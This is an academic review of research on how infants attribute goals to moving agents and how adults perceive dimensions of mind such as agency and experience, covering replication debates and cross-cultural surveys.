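The 1995 paper's title referred to Dennett's intentional stance, which involves attributing beliefs and desires to an agent. Gergely and colleagues argued that an infant must be able to judge whether an agent's action is rational to apply this stance, and that the 12-month-olds in their study had done so.

Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted the data but rejected this conclusion. They argued that the infants had attributed only a goal to the small circle. Anything with a goal adjusts its movements when circumstances change, and infants expect this flexibility, which Premack and Premack call motor competence. These adjustments usually follow automatically from perceiving the change, so they can be explained without a belief. When a pursuer follows its target to the left, there is no need to add that it believes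 turning left will bring it closer.

They also objected to making rationality a condition for having a goal, since this would make irrational agents impossible by definition. They imagined a ball that jumps higher than the barrier requires, one that flips twice on the way over, and a little man who cleans his glasses as he walks and does not look where he is going. All of them waste effort or take needless risks, yet an adult could easily say where they are headed.

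These examples expose a gap in the principle of rational action. Read strictly, it gives a yes-or-no answer, so the ball that jumps a little too high has no goal. If infants tolerate some waste, the theory needs to specify how much, and goal attribution might then weaken gradually as behaviour becomes less efficient. However, Premack and Premack have no explanation for the 1995 control group. Those infants repeatedly saw a circle reach the same target, which ought to suggest a goal, but they showed no sign of attributing one. Premack and Premack call it an empirical question which paths lead infants to see a goal, while the efficiency principle at least explains why the circle's path did not.

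Csibra and Gergely themselves soon gave up the claim about beliefs and desires. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), they illustrate their new position with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. One answer is that it crossed to get to the other side, which refers to a state of the world that comes after the action and justifies it. Another is that it wanted to be on the other side, which refers to a state of the chicken's mind that comes before the action and causes it. They propose that infants start with explanations of the first kind and later extend them to the second.

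The extension turns the goal into the content of a desire and the constraints into the content of beliefs. In the barrier experiment this makes no difference to the prediction. An infant who thinks "the rectangle is in the way" and an infant who thinks "the circle believes the rectangle is in the way" will both expect a jump. The predictions differ only when the agent is wrong about the world or is pretending, because its behaviour may then make no sense in the world as it is. Csibra and Gergely suggest that such cases give a child a reason to introduce beliefs, and compare this to mathematicians introducing imaginary numbers so that every real number would have a square root. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) adds that the same principle applies throughout, first to the real situation and later to the situation as the agent represents it.

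They argued for this order of development mainly because relating an action to visible surroundings is less demanding than representing what someone else represents, and because in 1998 they knew of no evidence that infants under one year could do the latter. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out that infants have this ability. They also proposed a way to test whether the two abilities are separate. Autistic children have particular difficulty with tasks that require attributing mental states, so if goal attribution depended on the same ability, they should have difficulty with it too. Csibra later cited two studies in which autistic people attributed goals to animated shapes in the same way as typical children. This suggests that the two abilities can be separate, although it does not show which of them infants use.

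Other researchers continued to interpret the infant results in mental terms. Beier and Carey (2013), for example, cite the 1995 barrier experiment among the evidence that infants under two reason about agents in terms of their goals, attention, perception, and even knowledge. The experiment cannot support the claim about knowledge, because nothing in it was hidden from the small circle.

False-belief tasks are better suited to the question. In a typical version, an agent sees an object in one place, and the object then moves while the agent is not looking. An observer who considers what the agent believes should expect it to search the old location, while one who considers only the real situation should expect it to go to the new one. Onishi and Baillargeon published a study of this kind with 15-month-olds in 2005, and in 2010 Kovács and colleagues reported sensitivity to others' beliefs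 at seven months. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely accept that infants can attribute beliefs, but maintain that experiments on efficiency do not show this and that it is unclear whether infants in their first year use beliefs when they judge whether an action is efficient.

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that infants can pass false-belief tasks with an enhanced teleological stance. On this account, they divide a short stretch of behaviour into a goal and the means to it, and treat the information available to the agent as a constraint on those means, as they do walls and gaps. An agent that has not seen an object move can search for it efficiently only where it last saw the object. The infant need not suppose that an unobservable state inside the agent causes the search.

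This keeps the infant's task simple, but it narrows the difference between the two sides. An infant who tracks what an agent has and has not seen is tracking something particular to that agent, which a critic could reasonably call a simple form of belief. The two sides would still differ on how widely infants apply this information. Csibra notes that mental states become useful to an observer once they are independent of the action at hand, as when someone who dislikes wine opens a bottle and must therefore be planning to offer it to somebody else. If infants attribute beliefs in this fuller sense, they should be able to use what an agent learned while pursuing one goal to predict what it will do when pursuing another. A constraint that applies only to a brief stretch of behaviour would not allow this.

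## Which things infants treat as agents, and how well the findings replicate, 1998 to 2026

Infants attribute goals to some moving things but not others. In the barrier experiments they attributed a goal to a circle on a screen, but in other experiments of the same period they did not attribute one to a rod that touched a toy. Researchers have explained the difference in three ways. Some think particular cues, such as self-propelled movement, lead infants to treat a thing as an agent. Csibra and Gergely think infants attribute goals to anything that behaves efficiently. Others think infants learn about goals from their own actions and extend what they learn to other people and things.

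### Hands and rods

In Woodward's 1998 study, nine-month-olds linked a grasping hand to a particular toy rather than to the toy's location. Nine-month-olds who instead watched a rod about the size of the actor's arm touch the toy did not show this pattern. Six-month-olds showed it for the hand but not for a mechanical claw that gripped the toy. In Woodward's 1999 follow-up, the actor let the back of her hand drop onto the toy, and infants again showed no sign of expecting her to go for the same toy.

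The rod and the dropped hand gave infants little evidence of a goal, so these results don't establish that infants attribute goals only to people and only for familiar actions. *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) reviews experiments that supplied more evidence. When the back of the hand moved the toy to another place, six-month-olds linked the action to the toy. In work by Biro and Leslie, older infants attributed a goal to a wooden rod if it moved by itself and had a visible effect on the toy. The youngest, at six months, also needed to see the rod reach the toy in several different ways. Infants can therefore attribute goals to things without human features, and they seem to need less evidence as they get older.

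The basic result with people holds for more than one kind of action. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) list versions from other laboratories in which the agent picks up the object or the whole agent moves to it.

### Things that move by themselves

According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, Di Giorgio and colleagues found that babies only a few days old prefer to look at simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. This preference depends little on experience, but it shows only what attracts newborns' attention, and they may not expect the shapes to go anywhere in particular.

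*Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (Luo and Baillargeon, 2005) adapted Woodward's task by replacing the hand with a box that moved by itself. Five-month-olds, then the youngest infants known to attribute goals to people, also attributed a goal to the box. This is evidence against the view that infants start by attributing goals only to people and gradually extend them to other things.

Infants also expect different physical behavior from objects that move by themselves. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes another experiment, in which five-month-olds who had seen a box move by itself were not surprised when it reversed direction, stayed still when something hit it, or stayed in mid-air after a hand let go of it. The same events did surprise them if the box had previously moved only when a hand pushed it.

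But infants do not treat every self-propelled thing as an animal. Kominsky (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, reports that 10-month-olds looked longer when an object with fur or feathers turned out to be hollow if it had moved by itself than if a person had moved it. *There's something inside* notes that infants show no such surprise at a hollow self-propelled box without animal features, unless they have seen a person interact with it socially. Infants may therefore attribute a goal to a plain box without expecting it to have an animal's insides. The experiments used different methods and infants of different ages, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the distinction between goal-directedness and animacy.

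Self-propulsion does not always lead infants to attribute a goal. Infants in the 1995 control group saw a circle move by itself and formed no expectation about it. Biro and colleagues describe a study by Kamewari and colleagues in which 6.5-month-olds attributed a goal to a person and a humanoid robot that went around an obstacle, but not to a box that did the same. When Csibra repeated the experiment with a box that passed the obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, six-month-olds did attribute a goal to it. The difference is hard to explain with a simple version of either theory, because the first box already moved by itself and took an efficient route. Young infants apparently also needed to see the box reach the same end by different routes.

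To find out whether infants attribute goals only to objects that move by themselves, Biro and colleagues showed 42 infants aged 12 months an object that clearly did not. A yellow circle ran into a red one, which flew in an arc just high enough to clear a column and landed next to a blue circle. The column's height varied between trials, and the arc varied with it. After the researchers removed the column, infants looked longer when the red circle flew in an arc than when it went straight. They had apparently attributed a goal to the red circle even though they had seen another object launch it. The experiment had no control group to rule out a general preference for arcs. A similar experiment in 1999 did have one, but infants in that experiment could not see what set the object moving.

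In a second experiment, with 83 infants, the red circle travelled straight to the blue one, as either a purposeful agent or a rolling ball might. For half the infants, the red circle moved off as soon as the yellow circle touched it. For the others, it moved off half a second after the touch, so that it seemed to start by itself. All the infants then saw three new events, in which the red circle jumped over an obstacle, bumped into one, or hopped over empty space.

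Infants who had seen the immediate launch looked about equally long at the pointless hop, the jump and the bump. Those who had seen the delayed start looked longer at the hop than at the other two. Biro and colleagues conclude that self-propulsion makes infants more likely to see a goal in ambiguous movement, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They suggest that infants start out willing to attribute goals to anything and learn during their first year that things with goals usually move by themselves. Both experiments tested only 12-month-olds, so they cannot show this development. The evidence that self-propulsion makes infants more likely to see a goal is also modest, because infants looked significantly longer at the hop in only two of the six presentation orders.

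It is also unclear what goal the infants attributed to the circle. If they thought it wanted to reach the blue circle, the bump should have surprised them. Biro and colleagues suggest that it could equally have been getting away from the yellow circle, and that each infant accepted either goal. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.825 between how much longer an infant looked at the hop than at the jump and how much longer the infant looked at the hop than at the bump. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores include the same looking time for the hop and would correlate at 0.5 even if looking times for the three events were unrelated and equally variable.

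### Learning from their own reaches

The third explanation relies mainly on infants' own actions. Three-month-olds cannot yet reach for and grasp objects, and in Woodward's task they look equally long at both test events. In a 2005 study, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham put Velcro mittens on three-month-olds so that toys stuck to their hands. After playing with the toys, the infants expected an actor wearing the same kind of mittens to keep reaching for the same toy. Robson and Kuhlmeier note in *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (2016) that watching someone else use the mittens did not have this effect. Similarly, 10-month-olds who had practised pulling in a toy with a cane later understood the goal of someone else who used one, while those who had only watched the training did not.

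Experience of acting clearly helps infants attribute goals, but they also attribute goals to boxes, animated shapes and arms that move in biologically impossible ways. *Goal representation in the infant brain* reports that a region of the infant brain encodes the goals even of actions that infants cannot perform. Also, if an infant experiences only light, sound and movement when it acts, something else must explain how it comes to understand its own actions as having goals.

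Alternatively, three-month-olds may know that reaches have goals but not which kind. A hand that always goes to a bear on the left may be going for the bear or for the place. Woo, Liu and Spelke tested this in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people’s reaches* (2023) by giving three-month-olds evidence that favoured one goal or the other. In all five experiments, the objects changed colour and a bell sounded when the actor touched one of them. Afterwards, the actor touched either a different object or a different place.

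| What infants saw first | Mean look when the hand touched a different object | Mean look when it touched a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Reaches to one place for two objects | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| The same, but with new reaching paths in the test | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
| A hand falling on one object in two places, with the actor looking away | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

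When the actor had followed one object from place to place, infants looked longer if the hand went to a different object. When the actor had kept reaching to one place, they looked longer if the hand went elsewhere, even when the arm took a new path. These infants had no experience of grasping. Woo and colleagues conclude that infants can understand that reaches have goals without learning it from their own reaching, and that they learn later that the goal is usually an object. On this view, the mittens may have helped because infants saw that touching a toy makes something happen to it.

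The falling hand tests whether infants simply tracked which object or place made the bell ring. If they did, they should have responded to the falling hand as they did to the reach, since both produced the same effects. But the hand fell passively, it touched the object with its back, and the actor looked away, so the experiment does not show which of these differences from the reach mattered. The first experiment took place in a laboratory and the other four over video calls, although the fourth experiment and further analyses gave no sign that this explained the results.

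### Whether infants attribute agency in degrees

Infants' judgements of agency might come in degrees, as adults' ratings do, if each additional cue makes a thing look more like an agent. In 2013, Willem Frankenhuis and colleagues used animated chases to test whether cues add up in this way. They showed 4- and 10-month-olds two displays side by side, one of which always contained discs that moved like billiard balls. Infants strongly preferred a chase to the billiard-ball display. When the researchers tested three features of the chase separately, infants preferred discs that accelerated and, to a lesser extent, discs that homed in on a target, but sharp turns alone had no effect. The separate preferences added up to about as much as the preference for the full chase, or more.

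This shows that infants' interest grows with the number of effective cues, but not that they attribute more agency. Acceleration alone attracted nearly as much attention as the whole chase, even though a disc that only speeds up is not chasing anything. To show that attribution is graded, researchers would need to measure an expectation, such as that the pursuer will take a shortcut when one opens up, and find that it strengthens as they add cues. Even then, a stronger group average could mean that more infants attributed a goal, rather than that each infant attributed one more strongly.

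Self-propulsion and goal-directedness may also point to different objects as the agent. Biro and colleagues discuss a 1997 study by Rochat and colleagues in which infants distinguished a chase between two discs from unrelated movements. The fleeing disc turned unpredictably, so it looked self-propelled. The pursuer moved at a steady speed but continually adjusted its path to its target. An infant who relied on self-propulsion should pick out the fleeing disc as the agent, while one who relied on goal-directedness should pick out the pursuer. The result does not show which disc, if either, the infants picked out.

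### What a longer look means

Most of the evidence for all three explanations is looking times. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) argued that infants may look longer at an event because of how new or familiar it is compared with what they saw before, rather than because it surprises them. To separate these effects, they proposed using every event both to familiarise some infants and to test others.

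Novelty cannot explain the 1995 barrier result. A preference for the familiar might, but the control infants are evidence against this, since the jump was just as familiar to them and they showed no preference for it. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe the shift from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones as well documented but poorly understood.

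The central finding about efficiency also held up in a recent test. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) showed twenty-four 12-month-olds a shape that approached a strawberry. The infants looked for an average of 17.3 seconds when the shape took an unnecessary detour and 10.0 seconds when it went straight. The data were about 324 times more likely if infants expected efficiency than if they did not. Csibra is one of the researchers, so this is not an independent replication, but it used new displays.

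Another criticism is that looking times show how infants react to an action they have already seen, whereas a theory of how infants attribute goals should also explain how they predict what comes next. Robson and Kuhlmeier review studies in which infants looked at the target of a reach before the hand arrived. Six-, eight- and ten-month-olds did this for reaches with the whole hand, which they could make themselves. Only the eight- and ten-month-olds did it for a pincer grip, a skill that usually develops at about eight months. If infants predicted actions solely by working out the most efficient means to a goal, their own ability to make the grip should not affect their predictions.

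The philosopher Stephen Butterfill argues in *Goals and targets* that explaining such puzzles may require more than one process for tracking goals. Infants might, for example, predict a reach quickly with their own motor system and judge the efficiency of a shape's path by a different process. This would reconcile the eye movements with the barrier experiments, but the principle of rational action would then explain only some of what infants understand about goals.

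Measurements of the same infant also vary a great deal from one occasion to the next. McMillan and colleagues explain that testing more infants makes a group effect easier to detect but does not make any one infant's result more reliable. Researchers therefore cannot safely conclude from a single looking time per infant that one infant attributes agency more readily than another.

### Helpers and hinderers

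The best-known replication failure in this area is of a 2007 experiment that measured reaching. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. To prefer the helper for its helpfulness, infants would have to recognise what the climber was trying to do and care which character assisted it.

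Later attempts gave mixed results. In a 2011 version by Hamlin and Wynn, a puppet tried to open a box, and 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues failed twice to replicate this in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015). In *Stability of infants’ preference for prosocial others* (2017), Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues let 20 infants choose repeatedly. The infants' first choices resembled the earlier findings, but they did not consistently pick the helper after that. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.

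ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories founded in 2015, then organised a much larger test of the hill experiment. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and included 567 in the analysis. Of these, 49 percent chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an object that showed no sign of life, 56 percent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. A preference as strong as the one found in 2007 would have been obvious in a sample this large, so the original experiment greatly overestimated how strong a preference this procedure produces.

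Infants may still prefer helpers under other conditions. McMillan and colleagues caution that the null result could reflect the procedure or the COVID-19 pandemic. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that 11-month-olds looked more at a helper in a scene where a character lost a ball. That scene may produce a stronger effect than the hill scene, and looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. Because the experiment changed both the scene and the measure, it supports a preference for helpers but doesn't explain why studies using the hill scene failed to find one.

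None of these failures directly undermines the evidence that infants attribute goals. An infant could know that the climber is trying to get up the hill and still have no preference between the other two characters. The 2025 experiments by Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues tested these abilities separately. Twelve-month-olds expected a shape to take an efficient path to its strawberry, but in a separate experiment with the same introductory scenes, they did not expect a helper to remove the obstacle in the shape's way rather than one elsewhere. The ManyBabies project on whether toddlers take account of what an agent knows also failed to produce the predicted result, but that matters more for the dispute over whether infants attribute beliefs than for the simpler claim that they attribute goals.

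## Agency and experience as dimensions of perceived mind, 2007 to 2025

In the experiments described so far, infants and adults responded to something they had just watched. In surveys of mind perception, participants instead judge what various beings can do or feel, and psychologists look for a few dimensions that could explain the answers.

### The 2007 survey

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports the online survey that most later work either builds on or disputes. Seven of the survey's 13 characters were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, a man, a woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the participant. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot built to interact socially with people.

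Eighteen of the surveys each dealt with a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain or exercising self-control. Participants saw all 78 possible pairs of characters and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of it. Another six surveys asked for personal judgements, such as which character the participant liked more. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, about 100 for each question.

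Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to get one score per character for each capacity, giving a table of 13 rows and 18 columns. They then applied principal components analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few new scores, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The first score captures as much of the variation as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

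The first component accounted for 88 percent of the variance and the second for 8 percent. Gray and colleagues then rotated the components, a standard step that redistributes the variance so that each component lines up with its own group of capacities, and named the two dimensions experience and agency. Experience covered 11 capacities, and hunger, fear, pain and pleasure were the most closely tied to it. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

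Gray and colleagues attributed 88 percent of the variance to experience and 8 percent to agency, but those percentages belong to the components before rotation. The supplement lists how strongly each capacity is tied to each dimension, and those figures imply that experience and agency each account for about 48 percent after rotation. The 88 percent is better understood as the share explained by a general tendency for characters rated higher on one capacity to be rated higher on the others too.

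Participants rated adults high on both dimensions. They attributed much agency and little experience to God, considerable experience and little agency to the infant, and some agency but very little experience to the robot Kismet. Kismet's scores need careful interpretation because participants had probably never seen it in action. They judged it from a photograph and a short text saying that it perceives social signals and responds with its gaze, face, posture and babbling. The scores are also relative, so a participant could rate Kismet as better at planning than a fetus without believing that Kismet can plan.

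Participants with stronger religious beliefs attributed less agency to the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman, and more to God. Republicans attributed less agency to the robot than Democrats did. Gray and colleagues made 234 such comparisons and found 23 statistically significant differences, about twice as many as expected by chance, so some of them may not be real.

### Blame and protection

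The six personal judgements linked the dimensions to morality. One survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. The other four judgements, such as which character to save from destruction and which is more likely to have a soul, correlated with both dimensions.

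Gray and colleagues related this to an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. On their account, people hold a being responsible to the extent that they see agency in it, and protect it to the extent that they see experience in it.

The correlation with punishment is partly to be expected, because one of the seven capacities that make up agency is telling right from wrong, and people would naturally hold a character who scores high on it responsible. Each correlation also rests on only 13 characters, and no one tested whether changing a character's perceived agency changed its perceived guilt. Still, the characters ranked differently on the two moral questions, which would be hard to explain if people saw them as differing only in how much mind they had.

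When people judge a real event, they may not see only agency in the attacker and only experience in the victim. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, point out that an observer might ask whether the victim provoked the attack, which concerns the victim's agency, or whether the attacker feels remorse, which concerns the attacker's experience.

### A more demanding kind of agency

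People who attributed agency to a character in this survey were claiming much more about it than people do when they see a dot pursue a goal. For self-control, respondents judged which character was more capable of "exercising self-restraint over desires, emotions, or impulses". The morality item included trying to do the right thing, and the emotion recognition item was about understanding how others feel. Only the planning item mentioned goals, and it combined working toward a goal with making plans.

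Results from this survey and its successors cannot be used to measure how goal-directed people think something is. A viewer can see one disc chase another without crediting the chaser with any of the capacities the survey groups under agency. Adults who watch a five-month-old reach for a toy have no doubt about what the infant wants, yet the infant in the survey scored low on agency.

### Body, heart and mind

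Other psychologists doubted that there were just two dimensions, partly because the 2007 analysis used so little data. In *Varieties of experience*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016) point out that researchers who use such methods normally want many more observations than variables, whereas averaging had left Gray and colleagues with 13 observations of 18 variables. An analysis of so small a table was unlikely to produce much more than one dimension.

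The other concern is which capacities each dimension contains. In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There*, Malle (2019) notes that several capacities belonged almost equally to both. Consciousness, for instance, correlated at 0.71 with experience and 0.69 with agency. Malle also finds the agency items a mixed group, since memory and emotion recognition are not obviously forms of agency.

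Weisman and colleagues had each participant rate one entity on 40 capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable), rather than compare many characters on one capacity. In the first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot. The researchers picked these two because they expected people to disagree about them, and when everyone grants or everyone denies a capacity, its ratings can't show which other capacities go with it. A second study repeated the first with 406 people. In a third, 400 people rated both side by side, and in a fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities ranging from a stapler to an adult human.

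All four studies produced the same three factors, which Weisman and colleagues called body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt) and mind (remembering, seeing, recognising someone). There was no separate agency factor, and capacities that might be called agentic were spread across all three, with free will under body, self-restraint and telling right from wrong under heart, and working toward a goal and making choices under mind.

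This division resembles the three senses in which one might call the robot vacuum cleaner an agent. Weisman and colleagues suspect that participants took "free will" to mean starting to move without an outside cause, which is close to animacy. That would explain why it fell in the same group as hunger and pain. Working toward a goal was grouped with perception and memory, as one would expect of goal-directedness. Self-restraint, the most demanding of these capacities, was grouped with the social emotions. So people who attributed one kind of agency to a robot did not necessarily attribute another. Participants readily accepted that the robot could see things and sense temperatures, but denied that it had free will or could tell right from wrong.

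Malle independently found three dimensions, with somewhat different contents. In the first of several studies, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, such as a rabbit, a robot or a city council, on 28 capacities. Malle kept the three components that were larger than chance would produce, judging by randomly shuffled data. These were affect, which included hunger, pain, anger and joy; moral and mental regulation, which included deliberating, choosing, having values and feeling shame; and reality interaction, which included perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating.

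Malle concludes that the agency dimension of 2007 combines two more specific ones, regulation (governing oneself) and reality interaction (dealing with the world). A second study, with 54 capacities, placed setting goals under regulation, and seeing, learning and moving under reality interaction. Weisman's studies had grouped working toward a goal with perception and memory. People may well distinguish between choosing a goal and pursuing one, but the two researchers used different lists of capacities and different entities, so the contrast could have other causes.

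The number of dimensions can also depend partly on the researcher's judgement. When Malle asked people which capacities they would want a robot to have, rather than which ones it has, the comparison with shuffled data again suggested three dimensions. Malle could not interpret them and chose five instead, with positive feelings separate from negative ones and moral capacities separate from understanding other people.

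### Averaging over people or over targets

Weisman and colleagues tested whether their longer list of capacities explained the disagreement with Gray. They repeated the 2007 survey with 248 people and again found two dimensions much like experience and agency, which accounted for 39 and 42 percent of the variance after rotation. They then used the 2007 procedure with all 40 of their own capacities and 549 people. They still found two dimensions, so the longer list did not explain the disagreement.

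They suggest that the task explains the different results. Comparing many characters on one capacity makes participants think about how the characters differ, while rating one character on many capacities makes them think about how the capacities differ. But the 2007 procedure, unlike theirs, also averages over participants before the analysis, and averaging alone can change the structure. For example, suppose four people rate a robot, a frog and a dog from 0 to 6. In each cell, the first number is the rating for feeling pain and the second is the rating for feeling pride.

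| Rater | Robot | Frog | Dog | Average over targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 2 | 4, 3 | 6, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Ben | 2, 0 | 4, 1 | 6, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Carla | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Dev | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Average over raters | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 3, 2 |

A researcher who averages over the raters keeps only the bottom row. In that row, ratings of pain and pride rise together from robot to frog to dog, with a correlation of 1, so the two capacities seem to belong to one dimension.

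A researcher who averages over the targets keeps only the last column. Ana and Ben both attribute a lot of pain to the targets, but Ana also attributes a lot of pride and Ben does not. Carla and Dev attribute less pain and differ over pride in the same way. The correlation between pain and pride is now 0, so they seem to be separate dimensions. Both conclusions are correct, but the first describes differences between the robot, the frog and the dog, and the second describes differences between the four people judging them.

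If twelve different people had supplied the twelve pairs of ratings, the correlation would be 0.54. In Weisman's first study, each person likewise rated only one entity, so the results mix the two kinds of difference.

Bögemann, Harris and Nestler (2025), in *A question of perspective*, surveyed two samples, of 157 and 150 people, and analysed differences between targets separately from differences between perceivers. In both samples, the targets differed along two dimensions that matched agency and experience, and the perceivers differed along three that matched body, heart and mind. The same participants produced both structures, so the disagreement between two and three dimensions can arise without two different tasks.

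The result also affects how to interpret body, heart and mind, which Weisman and colleagues presented as the components into which ordinary people divide mental life. If these dimensions come mostly from differences between perceivers, they may instead describe how people disagree, for example because one person is reluctant to grant emotions to anything that is not human. Bögemann and colleagues found that a perceiver's position on these dimensions is related to demographics, personality and spiritual belief, and that the dimensions depend on which targets people are judging. However, the same three factors appeared in Weisman's fourth study, which used 21 entities as different as a stapler and a chimpanzee. Differences between the entities must have contributed a great deal to those ratings, so disagreement between raters may not be the whole explanation.

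### A single dimension

In 2022, psychologists in Sydney argued that perceived mind has only one dimension. In their four studies of 37 to 156 students each, every student rated every entity on every capacity. The entities, 40 in the first three studies and 43 in the last, included people of different ages, animals, rocks, chairs, institutions and natural forces. Some students rated one entity on all the capacities before moving to the next, and others rated all the entities on one capacity at a time.

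The first component accounted for about 85, 83, 82 and 80 percent of the variance in the four studies. The researchers used nine methods to decide how many components to keep. All nine gave one component in the last two studies, and eight did in the first. The order of the questions made no substantive difference, which is further reason to doubt that the task explains the dispute.

These percentages are close to the 88 percent that the first component captured in 2007. Both data sets contain one large dimension that runs from no mind to an adult human mind, and the dispute is over whether the remaining variance justifies a second dimension. Gray and colleagues kept any component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it accounts for more variance than an average capacity. With 18 capacities, a component needs more than 5.6 percent of the variance to pass. With the six capacities that three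 of the Sydney studies used, it would need more than 16.7 percent, so a second component as small as the one in 2007 would fail. The Sydney group did not rely on this rule alone, but they acknowledge that their short lists may have missed part of mental life and that more capacities might change the structure.

The choice of entities also affects which dimensions a survey finds. Suppose people rate a robot 0 for hunger and 4 for planning, and a frog 5 for hunger and 1 for planning. Across these two, hunger and planning are negatively correlated. Add a rock, with 0 for both, and an adult human, with 6 for both, and the correlation becomes 0.41. Adding a second object and a second adult with the same ratings raises it to 0.65. A survey with many objects and many people will therefore tend to find one strong dimension, because these entities are rated low on everything or high on everything.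 Entities like the robot and the frog, which are rated high on one capacity and low on the other, show whether agency and experience can vary separately. Haresamudram (2025, *Mind and Body*) used 12 characters, nine of them chatbots, voice assistants and robots, and found yet another pair of factors, one roughly for carrying out tasks and the other for feeling and reflecting.

A second dimension can be useful even if it is small. A single scale of mind could not explain why people in 2007 were more willing to punish some characters but more reluctant to harm others. The Sydney scale may be sufficient for measuring how much mind people see in a thing overall, but it would be a poor choice for finding out whether they see it as an agent.

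### Tests in other cultures

The early surveys mostly reached Americans. Of the 2007 participants, 78 percent were white and 70 percent Christian, and all of Weisman's 2017 participants had accounts based in the United States. A team led by Weisman later asked 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu simple questions about ten entities, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love.

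In all five countries, both adults and children aged six to 12 grouped cognitive abilities separately from bodily sensations. Sloat, in *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions*, reports that adults in the United States, Thailand and China treated emotions as a third category, comparable to heart, while adults in Ghana and Vanuatu had no clear equivalent. Adults in Ghana grouped love and pride with cognitive abilities. Those in Vanuatu grouped pride with bodily sensations and happiness with cognitive abilities.

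The difference may partly reflect what the researchers asked. In *What the mind is*, Malle (2021) notes that the 23 capacities in these interviews did not cover morality or understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, which formed a strong dimension of their own in American studies that included them. Malle suggests that emotion and cognition might have separated in Ghana and Vanuatu too if the interviews had included moral and social capacities to contrast them with. The omission matters particularly for agency, because Gray and colleagues counted morality and recognizing emotions as part of it. The project therefore supports a widespread distinction between body and mind, but it did not fully test whether people everywhere distinguish agency from experience.

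In two later studies, adults judged when people acquire mental capacities, rather than which things have them. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* reports that American adults who judged infants and children of different ages distinguished bodily sensation from cognition and control, much as in the earlier work. They also separated social connection, such as humour and love, from negative feelings, such as distress and frustration. In *How Does the Mind Grow* (2026), Xianwei Meng and colleagues asked adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States at what age a person first becomes capable of each of 40 things.

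In all six countries, the answers followed two dimensions. One covered seeing, fear, hunger and pain, which people expect early in life, and the other covered reasoning, beliefs, self-restraint and pride, which they expect later. The second overlaps with perceived agency but is not the same, since pride belonged to experience in the 2007 survey. Meng argues in Nagoya University's *Born with or learned* that the rival models need not contradict each other, because people perceive a different structure when they compare humans with robots than when they think about how a child develops. The answers also fit the infant's place in the 2007 survey, since adults who expect hunger and fear early and self-restraint late should attribute much experience and little agency to a five-month-old.

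## Better and worse examples of an agent, 2009 to 2026

Average ratings in the mind surveys run from rocks and chairs at the bottom to human adults at the top, with animals and machines in between. This may be because people's concept of an agent is graded by typicality, with a dog as a good example and a robot vacuum as a poor one. The obvious test is the typicality rating task that Rosch and Mervis used.

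No published study appears to have asked people to rate how good an example of an "agent" different things are. The word is an obstacle, because many English speakers would think of a spy or a real estate agent. A researcher would have to use a phrase such as "something that acts toward goals of its own", and the ratings would then depend on the phrase. Researchers have instead asked people what various things can feel, think or do. *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* lists some of these things, including fish, an enchanted chair, the Catholic Church and the pop group Destiny's Child.

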